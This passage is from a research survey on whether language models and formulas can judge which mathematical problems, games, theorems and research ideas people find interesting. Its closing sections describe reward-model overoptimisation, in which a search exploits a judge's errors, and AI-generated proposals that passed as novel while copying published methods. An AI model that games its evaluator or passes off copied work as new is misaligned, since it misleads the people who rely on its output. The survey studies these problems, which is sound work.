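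In a survey at the 2024 Olympiad, 48 participants rated how important 11 criteria, such as a simple and elegant statement or a surprising result, were in making a problem interesting, using a four-point scale. For every criterion, some thought it very important and others thought it not important at all. When asked 50 times, most models gave only one or two different answers for each criterion. Only the 7B and 24B Mistral models showed a range similar to the participants'.

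Comparing the reasons that people and models report is weaker evidence than comparing their ratings, because people can be wrong about their reasons, as Polanyi's subjects were when they named the wrong syllables. The survey also asked for ratings of individual Olympiad problems, but most received only one or two, too few to compare with a model's.

### Problems written by models

A machine that explores mathematics by itself will have to judge problems that machines wrote. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 contest problems, removed 12 that were invalid, and showed 24 of the rest to 30 new participants without saying where the problems came from. The participants liked them reasonably well, giving average ratings of 59 for Mistral 7B's, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen 235B Thinking's, with no significant difference between the models.

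But the models could hardly predict which of these problems people would prefer. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 (r, not r²) with people's, whereas even the worst model reached 0.69 on the human-written problems. The p-value was 0.11, meaning that if the two sets of ratings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong in about 11 percent of such studies. That isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and it was the best of several results. Models that agreed more with people about the human-written problems tended to agree slightly less about these, though that could easily be chance.

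With only 24 problems, the true correlation for the best judge could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.65. The human averages were also noisy, often by more than ten points either way, because only 15 people rated each problem.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because machine-written problems differ in kind from human-written ones. When they plotted the problems by textual similarity, the two groups formed separate clusters. Another possible explanation is that the human-written set ranged from trivial sums to real puzzles, while every machine-written problem was an attempt at an interesting contest question. A model that can tell good problems from dreadful ones may fail to tell good from slightly better, whoever wrote them. Testing this would require a set of human-written problems that are all of similar quality.

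Either explanation is a problem for delegating these judgements to a model. A system that generates its own problems needs a judge that works on machine-written ones, and once the system generates them competently, most of the judge's choices will be close.

The human ratings weren't a perfect standard either. One of Mistral 7B's problems defines $d$ by the equations $d = -2w + 17$ and $2d - 6w - 6 = 0$, defines $i$ by two more, and asks for the remainder when $d$ is divided by $i$. Participants gave it an average score of 75, the second-highest in its batch. Solving the equations as printed gives $d = 11.4$ and $i = 3$, but remainders are normally defined only for whole numbers. The problem had passed the validity check, and presumably few of the participants who rated it highly had solved it.

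The study covers only contest mathematics, and its instructions asked people to take part only if they found mathematics problems interesting. The newest model it tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and later models might do better, though a study of games found that a more capable model can match people's judgements less closely.

### Games that nobody has played

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 121 two-player games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses with different boards or winning conditions. More than 450 people read the rules and, without playing, judged either how a game was likely to turn out or how much fun it would be. About 20 people answered each question about each game, and each model answered it 20 times.

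The first question has a correct answer if both players play perfectly, and Collins and colleagues could estimate it for 78 of the games. People's average predictions matched these estimates with an $R^2$ of 0.62. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, the $R^2$ was 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. Agreement with people rose from o1 to o3 and then fell with GPT-5, which didn't make the mistakes that the novices had made in judging some of the games. Prompting could bring o3 closer to perfect play, but making GPT-5 answer like a novice was harder.

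There is no correct answer to how fun a game is, and more advanced models' judgements of fun were sometimes closer to people's and sometimes further away. Where Collins and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it nearly always covered how challenging the game was, but for several models it mentioned novelty only about half the time. The reasoning models generally used far less computation to judge fun than to estimate the likely result, although fun is arguably harder to judge.

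For some games, people split into two groups, one expecting fun and the other boredom. Most models did not reproduce this split, though GPT-5 did for at least one game. If half the players would rate a game 90 and the other half 10, a model that predicts 50 matches the average exactly but is 40 points away from every player's rating.

### Ideas for research group leaders

Judging contest problems or board games is very different from choosing what to research. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, studied a closer task with 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation. GPT-4 wrote each leader up to 48 proposals for joint projects with an unnamed colleague, and the leader rated them from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The 4,451 ratings averaged 2.40. The most common rating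 was 1, but a quarter of the proposals got a 4 or 5.

Gu and Krenn then tested whether a model could pick out that quarter. GPT-4o was given two proposals at a time, with titles of the researchers' recent papers, and predicted which would interest its reader more. A system like the one used to rank chess players turned tens of thousands of these comparisons into a ranking of about 3,000 proposals. Gu and Krenn scored the ranking by its AUROC, the probability that it places a highly rated proposal above a lower-rated one, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o scored 0.67 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.60. A small neural network trained on the leaders' ratings scored 0.63 using only data on how the proposals' main concepts are connected and cited in the literature.

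These scores are far from reliable but could still save a reader time. Among the network's top five proposals, 49 percent had earned a 4 or 5, compared with 46 percent among GPT-4o's. Both are about twice what a random choice would give. Proposals for the same leader could appear in both the network's training and test data, so its result may partly reflect having learned which leaders rate generously.

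Each proposal got only one rating, so there is no noise ceiling to compare these scores with. If the leaders would have given quite different ratings a week later, 0.67 might be close to the best any judge could do.

The results also cast some doubt on using citations as a stand-in for interest, as Tong and colleagues did to train their judge. Proposals built on pairs of concepts that a model expected to be highly cited averaged 2.35, while those built on random pairs averaged 2.45. That difference is small and could be due to chance. But Gu and Krenn also found that proposals involving heavily cited concepts had higher predicted impact and lower ratings from the group leaders. This may be because the leaders see little left to do on heavily cited topics.

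Better models did not clearly produce better ideas. In a smaller comparison, six physics group leaders gave an average rating of 2.47 to ideas that doctoral students had written in ten minutes each, 2.50 to ideas from GPT-4 and 2.58 to ideas from the much newer GPT-5.2. The differences are well within the margin of error. Gu and Krenn did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

### Whose judgement should a model match?

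The group leaders preferred proposals that involved colleagues whose work was close to their own. Gu and Krenn can't tell whether the leaders disliked interdisciplinary projects or cared more about their own subject. If they cared more about their own subject, one leader might rate a proposal 5 and another rate it 1 without either being wrong.

Experts in one subject can also disagree. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, found that mathematicians' opinions of proofs vary along four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated. Two mathematicians could therefore agree about a proof's qualities and still rank it differently, because one cares more about beauty and the other about utility. A single score has to weight these qualities, and any choice of weights will match some mathematicians' interests better than others'.

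Researchers have not settled how much mathematicians disagree. Inglis told Scientific American that mathematicians in his own research had disagreed about the quality of proofs. He was therefore surprised, though persuaded, when another study found that people's aesthetic judgements of mathematics were fairly stable.

Gangloff studied choices instead of ratings and found considerable agreement. A single set of weights on theorem features, such as proof length, predicted which Mathlib theorems people mark as important, list or name. Its accuracy above chance was 91 to 99 percent of that achieved by weights fitted separately to each kind of choice. Individual paper authors also differed in taste, and these differences were stable from one half of an author's work to the other but small compared with the tastes they shared.

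This is consistent with the disagreement among the Olympiad participants, who said how much each criterion mattered to them. People with different reasons can still pick the same theorem. Gangloff's method can also detect only differences in taste that show up in the features it measures. The choices don't record people's reasons, so Gangloff suggests adding direct ratings by experts, and cites a 2026 survey on interesting geometric theorems by Pedro Quaresma and Pierluigi Graziani.

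Whose judgements a model should match depends on what the model is for. A tutoring program should predict what its pupil will enjoy, even if a professor would find it trivial, so GPT-5's difficulty in judging problems as a novice would be a handicap. A program that sorts new papers for mathematicians should ignore the judgements of people who enjoyed finding the remainder of 11.4. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a system that chooses research problems may need to meet a higher standard than one that designs lessons.

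Gangloff proposes starting with the shared weights and adjusting them slightly for the person or community the system serves. That seems sensible for a working mathematician, but Gangloff studied only the choices of people who write or curate mathematics. The weights might need a much larger adjustment for a twelve-year-old.

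## Formulas and trained judges tested on what experts single out

Data-mining programs were already producing true but dull output decades ago. They search a database for rules of the form "if A, then C" and can return thousands of them. In hospital records, such a program may find that if a patient is pregnant, then the patient is female, which is perfectly accurate but obvious.

By the early 2000s researchers had proposed more than 40 formulas for ranking such rules by interest. One of the simplest is

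$$\frac{P(A \text{ and } C)}{P(A)\,P(C)},$$

which compares how often A and C occur together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other. If half of a hospital's patients are female, the pregnancy rule scores 2, because a pregnant patient is twice as likely to be female as a patient picked at random. No rule that ends in "female" can score higher.

Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken (2005), in *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest*, tested 11 of these formulas on eight datasets, on subjects such as intensive care and university admissions. For each dataset, they asked one expert to rate nine rules from 1 (already known) to 3 (new and truly interesting). In 31 of the 88 combinations of formula and dataset, the formula's scores and the expert's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.6 in the right direction, which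 they counted as strong, but no formula was clearly the best.

Of the 31 strong correlations, 26 came from three data sets, where almost any formula worked. On each of the other five, only one formula worked, and it was usually a different one. Some of these successes were probably luck, since with only nine rules a useless formula would show a strong correlation about 4 percent of the time. In two cases the formula gave a value for only two of the nine rules, and two points always give a perfect correlation, positive or negative.

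A year earlier, *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis* (Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues, 2004) had compared about 40 formulas with one medical expert's opinion of rules about hepatitis patients. Several formulas beat random selection in both rounds of the study, but the formula that came first in the second round had come 34th in the first. Different formulas tended to be right about different rules, so Ohsaki and colleagues suggested combining them, for example with a weighted sum of their scores. Gangloff does much the same for theorems, using thousands of recorded choices instead of one expert's labels.

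### What mathematicians mark, list and name

The choices come mainly from Mathlib, the library of computer-checked mathematics, which contains about 237,000 theorems written by hand. Gangloff counts three ways in which people single out a theorem:

- The people who write a Mathlib file often list its main results at the top. They have marked 3,205 theorems in this way, about one in 74.
- Curators link theorems from four lists, which include 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate degree.
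- The note attached to a theorem may call it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". This applies to 1,684 theorems.

The three groups of theorems overlap very little, so a score that predicts which theorems belong to each is unlikely to reflect only the peculiarities of one group.

Gangloff describes each theorem by 15 features that a program can compute as soon as someone has proved it. Those of the statement include its length, the number of its hypotheses, how unexpected its wording is to a language model and how much it differs from earlier theorems. Those of the proof include its length relative to the statement and its height, meaning the longest chain of earlier results that it rests on. Another feature measures how widely the proof draws on different subfields. If a fraction $p_k$ of the results it uses come from subfield $k$, the value is

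$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

A proof that uses only algebra gets 0, and one that draws equally on algebra and topology gets 1.

Proofs are longer in some subfields than in others, so Gangloff converts every feature to a percentile within the theorem's own subfield. The score is then a weighted sum,

$$I(x) = w_1\varphi_1(x) + w_2\varphi_2(x) + \dots + w_{15}\varphi_{15}(x),$$

where $\varphi_k(x)$ is the value of feature $k$ for theorem $x$. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate the chosen theorems from the rest, and Gangloff tests them on files that played no part in the fitting.

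Under the fitted weights, a theorem scores higher if its proof is long relative to its statement, if it builds on a long chain of earlier results, if its proof uses several subfields, and if it differs from earlier theorems. It scores lower if the wording of its statement is hard for a general language model to predict, whereas a measure of interest based on prediction error would score it higher.

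Gangloff compares this formula with Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model released in 2024. He hides the theorem's name and asks the model how significant working mathematicians would consider the result, on a scale from 0 to 9. The model's score is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 4 a probability of 60 percent and 7 a probability of 40 percent, the score is 5.2.

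The table gives each method's AUROC for telling chosen theorems from unchosen ones in the same subfield.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the proof | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
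| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature does as well as all 15 together. Some recent systems for automated mathematics use the ratio of proof to statement as their only measure of interest, but that ratio does much worse than either the full set of features or the judge. Combining the features with the judge works best for all three kinds of choice.

Even with the best of these scores, a reader looking for the main results would have to read many other theorems. In a subfield with 10,000 unmarked theorems, an AUROC of 0.783 means that a marked theorem would have, on average, about 2,170 of them ranked above it. Adding the judge would reduce this only to about 1,870. Some of those theorems may well be interesting too, since a file's author marks only a few.

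HR's productivity measure and Bengio and Malkin's ideal library both reward later use. Surprisingly, when Gangloff added measures of later use to the 15 features, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.003. For theorems, at least, an exploring program loses very little by having to judge a theorem before it has been used.

### When the judge sees the proof

The table is somewhat unfair to the judge, which was given only the statement, while many of the features come from the proof. Gangloff therefore gave the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems and compared it with the features on those theorems. The two tied within the margin of error on main results (0.761 for the judge and 0.748 for the features) and on named theorems (0.794 and 0.812). On curated lists the judge scored higher, at 0.820 to 0.775. Combining the two raised the score for main results to 0.790, so each captured some information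 that the other missed.

Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on the lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey, rather than to memorised famous statements. If memorisation explained the lead, it should be largest on lists of landmark theorems and absent on the undergraduate curriculum, but it was about the same on every list. This argument isn't entirely convincing, because language models are trained on many textbooks that contain the undergraduate theorems, so the judge might have memorised those just as well. Neither knowledge of the canon nor memorisation would help much with a theorem that nobody has taught yet.

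There is better evidence that the judge doesn't depend on having read about a result. Gangloff also tested it on research papers, asking it to find the results that authors stated in their introductions. It scored 0.702 on papers posted after its release and 0.674 on papers from 2010 to 2018. The difference probably comes from the older files being incomplete, but a judge relying on memory would have scored higher on the older papers.

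The judge tied with the features but could easily outperform them if it were updated, because Qwen2.5-32B is already an old model and a current one may judge theorems better. The features will improve only if somebody thinks of new ones. Size alone may not help the judge much, since Llama 3.1 70B, from the same period but with more than twice as many weights, rated theorems in nearly the same order as Qwen.

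### How much taste is shared

Gangloff's finding that mathematicians largely share one taste rests on how well a single set of weights can serve for all three kinds of choice. On main results the shared weights reached an AUROC of 0.758, and weights fitted to main results alone reached 0.783. Since chance is 0.5, the shared weights kept

$$\frac{0.758 - 0.5}{0.783 - 0.5} = \frac{0.258}{0.283} \approx 91\%$$

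of the predictive power, the lowest share for any of the three kinds.

This figure slightly overstates how well the shared weights predict the marked theorems, because those theorems helped to determine the weights. A stricter test predicts the main results with weights that Gangloff fitted only to another kind of choice. Weights from the curated lists reached 0.737, which by the same calculation keeps 84 percent of the predictive power. Weights from the named theorems reached 0.706, which keeps 73 percent. The groups still agree a good deal, but less than the 91 percent figure suggests.

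Gangloff found no sign that algebraists and probabilists value different things in a theorem. Weights fitted to each subfield separately predicted that subfield's main results slightly worse than weights fitted to all subfields together. However, the separate weights were fitted to less data, so small differences in taste could have gone unnoticed.

Agreement within Mathlib might only reflect its contributors' culture, so Gangloff also applied the shared weights to two other formal libraries. In Metamath's main library, they predicted a list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to that list (0.769 against 0.778). In HOL Light, the shared weights did better than the library's own weights at predicting theorems named after people, but worse at predicting its list of famous theorems.

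They did worse than chance on Metamath's other named results, with an AUROC of 0.416. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, so a name can indicate that a result is useful rather than interesting.

### Papers, definitions and near copies

The formula depends on the proof steps and dependencies that a formal library records, many of which authors leave unstated in ordinary papers. Across 20,144 papers, Gangloff tried to predict which results the authors had put in the introduction. Predictions from features of the statement scored 0.529, barely above chance, and those from features of the proof scored 0.626. The judge scored 0.669, and adding the proof features raised its score only slightly. This test was harder than the one on Mathlib because it compared each chosen result with others from the same paper, many of which the authors also considered important, but it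 is closer to what a reader of new papers needs.

Neither method is much good at identifying the definitions that Mathlib's contributors mark as main. The features scored 0.609 and the judge only 0.549. The amount of later use was a better guide, at 0.677, although it had added nothing for theorems. Gangloff also found that the form of a definition didn't help predict its later use. This is a serious problem for programs like HR and FERMAT, which spend much of their time deciding which definitions to develop. Gangloff suggests that such a program keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by how useful it proves.

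A program that explores mathematics will also produce many near copies of each good theorem. Alongside the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, for example, it might prove that some prime is larger than a million. To test whether the features could find the original, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. These included special cases, weaker or more general versions, and trivial changes. Gangloff kept only the variants that a prover could prove.

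After Gangloff removed the trivial variants and fitted new weights to this task, the features ranked the original first in 62 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent for the judge and 26 percent for a random choice. Nearly all of that success came from features that measure how well a statement fits the text before it in the file. Authors write that text to lead up to the theorem they have chosen, so it reveals which statement is the original.

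Without those features, and with the trivial variants included, the formula found the original 33 percent of the time and the judge 34 percent, compared with 21 percent by chance. Even this small advantage came from detecting how the language model builds variants. When Gangloff removed the features that most directly revealed this and trained the formula without special cases, it ranked a special case above the original 84 percent of the time. The formula can distinguish an important theorem from a minor lemma but can't choose between versions of the same theorem.

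### Learning from citations

Most sciences have no equivalent of Mathlib, but nearly all have citations. Tong and colleagues treated citations as the joint verdict that Hume wanted from qualified judges, and built their training data from 2.1 million papers. They paired papers from the same subfield and period, and kept a pair only if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30 percent of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 80 would not, because the gap is only 20 percent of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them from physics.

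The model writes out its reasoning and then predicts which paper has more citations. Training gives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, which makes the kinds of reasoning that earn rewards more likely. In one example the model correctly picks a paper on an optimisation method over one on producing training data, partly because it predicts that such methods will stay in use for longer. That is a sensible reason to expect citations, but it concerns usefulness more than interest.

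The best trained model, which has 30 billion weights, scored 82.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.6. With 1,000 test pairs, a difference of about one point could easily be chance, so the training made a fairly small model about as good as a leading one at this task.

Tong and colleagues showed each model every pair of papers in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. One small model scored 5.3 percent before training and 61.9 percent afterwards. Much of that gain must have come from learning to give the same answer in both orders, which is unrelated to taste. The test also left out close calls, since one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

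Tong and colleagues ran several further tests to find out what the model had learned:

| Test of the 30-billion-weight model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online and in the news | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Some of the 2025 papers came out after the original model was released, so it couldn't have read them. Accuracy on those papers rose from 69.6 to 81.4 percent. The peer-review result is encouraging because referees' scores are closer to a considered judgement than citations are. But each pair matched a paper from the top tenth of submissions with one from the bottom tenth, so most of the choices were probably easy.

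Another test used 541 pairs of papers, each pair from the same computer scientist, subfield and quarter of the year. A famous author's papers tend to attract citations whatever they contain, and although the model isn't given names, it might infer from a topic that a paper came from a well-known group. That would help little within these pairs. Training still improved the model's accuracy by between 8 and 12 points, both here and in a similar test that matched papers closely by topic. So the model has learned something about the papers themselves. That may be what makes them interesting, useful or fashionable, and citation counts don't separate these qualities.

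### Using the judge to train an idea generator

To train their idea generator, Scientific Thinker, Tong and colleagues gave it the title and abstract of a paper and had it write eight ideas for a follow-up study. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and the reward for idea $i$ is the share of the other seven that it beats,

$$r_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j),$$

where $s(i,j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers $i$ to $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. An idea that beats five of the others earns about 0.71. The judge for this step was a smaller version with 4 billion weights, which had scored 77.3 percent on the citation test.

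After training, the larger Scientific Thinker's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5 percent of comparisons. They also beat GPT-5.2's ideas in 61 percent and GLM-5's in 58.5 percent, but beat Gemini 3 Pro's in only 43 percent.

GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, rather than people, judged these ideas by voting on which of two would receive more citations, so the models were partly judging their own work. Tong and colleagues defend this method by showing that the models' majority vote was right for 84.4 percent of pairs of published papers. But those papers reported completed research, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they carried out none of the ideas. An abstract for a study that nobody has done can promise results that the study would not deliver.

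A control experiment suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with citations. When Tong and colleagues trained the generator using the small judge without its citation training, the generator still beat its untrained version 73 percent of the time. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points on papers from later in the year, so citations did help somewhat, at least by the three models' assessments.

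### What these records measure besides interest

People cite papers for many reasons. Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that citations reflect visibility, prestige and networks of contacts more than quality. Gangloff points out that mathematicians may cite a technical lemma many times because their proofs need it, even if they don't find it interesting.

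Citations of individual theorems also show the influence of presentation. Gangloff looked at 4,244 papers where later authors had cited some results by number and ignored others. The best single source of predictions was whether the original authors had stated a result in the introduction and whether they had called it a theorem or something lesser, such as a lemma. This information gave an AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.601 for the features and the judge together. Many readers see only the introduction, so they are unlikely to cite results that it leaves out. But some of the effect must come from authors knowing which of their results are best.

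Curated lists and names have other biases. A curriculum includes theorems that are easy to teach, and a theorem's name usually goes to whoever proved it first, even if somebody later found a better version. A good result in a paper that few people read may never appear on any list. But Gangloff does not count fashion or history as a bias. If a theorem settles a century-old question, mathematicians really do find it more interesting for that reason and single it out.

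Gangloff's main defence is that these biases affect different records. Priority affects names, teaching affects curricula, and neither determines which theorems a Mathlib file's author marks as main results. If the same weights predict all three records, they probably reflect something the records have in common. This is a good reason to use several records, whereas Tong and colleagues trained on only one. Using several still can't remove a bias that all of them share, such as a preference for classical mathematics.

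Another possible record is what researchers choose to do next. Trehan and Chopra took 80 pairs of research directions, each containing one recommended for future work in a paper and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. They showed each pair in both orders to eight language models and asked which direction the project should pursue. The models chose the recommended direction both times in 45.0 to 67.5 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 25 percent. In a small pilot, ten people judged some of the same pairs and chose the recommended direction 61.1 percent of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given 50 percent.

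A simple formula that picks the direction worded more like the project description would have beaten all eight models. It would have chosen the authors' direction in 80 percent of the pairs, which is unsurprising because the alternative came from a different paper. The formula doesn't measure how interesting a direction is, so agreement with a record of choices isn't always evidence of taste. Authors may also recommend a direction because it is cheap or because they have already started on it. Trehan and Chopra therefore treat the authors' choice as a point of comparison, not as the right answer.

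In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science. They collected more than 90,000 research proposals from the models and compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 percent as well as the papers matched one another. They more often shared a paper's problem or motivation than its concrete approach. The comparison favours people somewhat, since researchers in 2026 could read each other's new work and the models could not.

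Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that match no published paper might be good ideas that everybody has missed. Experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and they gave the worst reviews to proposals that shared no ideas with a human paper. This suggests that what a field publishes is a reasonable guide to what its experts value, although those experts learned their standards in the same field and might also undervalue an idea that was ahead of it.

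## What happens when a system is optimised against the judge

A judge's accuracy on work that wasn't produced to score well with it is a poor guide to how it will do when a system searches for whatever it rates highest. Such a search finds good items, but it also finds the items the judge overrates most. The mathematicians who wrote Mathlib weren't trying to score well on Gangloff's formula, and the scientists whose papers Tong and colleagues collected weren't writing for a model that predicts citations, so accuracy on their work doesn't show how either judge would hold up under such a search.

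Suppose a judge of research ideas is right about 999 ideas in every 1,000, and gives its top score to the remaining one, which is worthless. A test on 200 ideas would probably miss the flaw. If someone generates ten ideas and takes the judge's favourite, the chance that it is worthless is about 1 percent. If they generate 5,000, the chance is more than 99 percent.

In the encryption objection to compression progress, a formula fails in the same way. Zhang and colleagues turned to language models because formulas have this weakness, so it matters whether a learned judge is any less vulnerable.

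### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models were trained to predict its preferences. A language model then wrote $N$ answers to each question, a small model selected the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

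As $N$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed the formula

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $R$ is the improvement over an average answer. The quantity $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from typical ones, and its square is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used in Bayesian surprise. The constant $a$ reflects how much selection helps at first, and $b$ how fast the judge's errors catch up. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

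With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from ($N$) | $d$ | True quality ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | −0.26 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Quality peaks near $N = 43$, and beyond about 182,000 the answer the judge scores highest is worse than one picked at random. The judge's score keeps rising throughout, so someone tracking only that score would not notice the decline.

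Random error in the judge can't explain the fall. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores one point higher is half a point better on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer would therefore always help, but by less than the increase in score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers in that data are usually better, the judge may learn to reward length, even in answers that are far too long.

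Larger judges and more training data reduced the problem. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not make the problem worse, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the judge deliberately, and that the formula might not hold for a model that was.

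The same rise and fall appears when developers train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this using GPT-4's judgements instead of people's. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

Newer work asks how much selection a given amount of human data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model

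$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much true quality varies, $K$ is the largest value that $d^2$ may take, $M$ is the number of comparisons people have made, and $p$ is the share of all possible items that are relevant to the question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more selection can't raise that limit and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

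Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling slowly. If every item is relevant ($p = 1$), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38 percent. Tong and colleagues had 720,341 pairs of papers, but most records of what people find interesting are far smaller, such as the 4,451 ratings that Gu and Krenn collected from research group leaders.

The square-root-of-a-logarithm law also fitted very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99, when Aouad and colleagues trained real judges of up to 4 billion weights on as many as 300,000 comparisons. Real judges might have been expected to escape this limit because they can learn general features that apply to items nobody compared. In the simplified model, each item's quality is unrelated to every other's, so the comparisons give no information about those items.

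All three studies used a model in place of people, so they don't show where the peak would be for human interest. Gao and colleagues add that human labels contain another source of error, because people sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want.

### False novelty

A search for new ideas can succeed with an old idea that the judge doesn't recognise. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, suspected that this had happened with a system built by Si and co-workers. Experts had rated the system's proposals as more novel than people's. Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 machine-written documents and told them to look for copying. The documents were 36 newly generated proposals from that system, four of its published examples, and ten papers by an early version of The AI Scientist.

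Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the supposed sources. They confirmed that seven documents matched an existing method step by step and that five more had taken a large part of their method from two or three earlier papers. These twelve documents are 24 percent of the total. The share rises to 36 percent with the claims that Gupta and Pruthi could not confirm because they could not reach an author.

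The system's own safeguard was to search the literature and have a language model compare each proposal with the ten most similar papers. This removed only about 1 percent of the proposals.

The way the system picked its best proposals may have favoured disguised copies of published work. Before the safeguard, a language model compared proposals in pairs over a five-round tournament. Published methods have usually passed peer review, so a disguised copy of one should do well in such a contest. Testing that guess would require checking the losing proposals for copying too.

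One objection is that the experts had been told to presume copying and had no human-written proposals for comparison. Some human-written proposals would surely have failed too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated the new proposals, is also a 2024 model, and models have since become much better at research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had 20 models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate program did the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts using less than half as much computing for its experiments (a factor of 2.3, 95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

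But Sherburn's problems were fixed in advance and every attempt received a score. Models seem weaker at choosing problems. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 agents that chose their own hypotheses within broad themes set by people. Their papers scored higher for rigour than human papers, but only 20 percent introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 percent of human papers.

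In that study, language models also rated the agents' work as less novel than human work. So a model judge can detect a lack of novelty, at least in a large body of work not selected for high novelty scores.

### Narrowing

Keeping only the highest-scoring items also tends to reduce variety. Suppose everyone in a group rates one idea 4 out of 5, while half the group rates another idea 5 and the other half rates it 1. The averages are 4 and 3, so a judge that correctly predicts the average will discard the idea that half the group likes best.

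Combining models from several companies, as developers sometimes do to get more variety, may not help much because the models may be too similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models overwhelmingly compared it to a river.

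Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared these figures only with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. Among pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 percent still have a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither study collected human answers, and people might repeat themselves too.

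Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which is encouraging, but more variety isn't always an improvement. Giving vision-language models 1,000 personalities in the rebuilt Picbreeder also produced more noisy, nondescript images.

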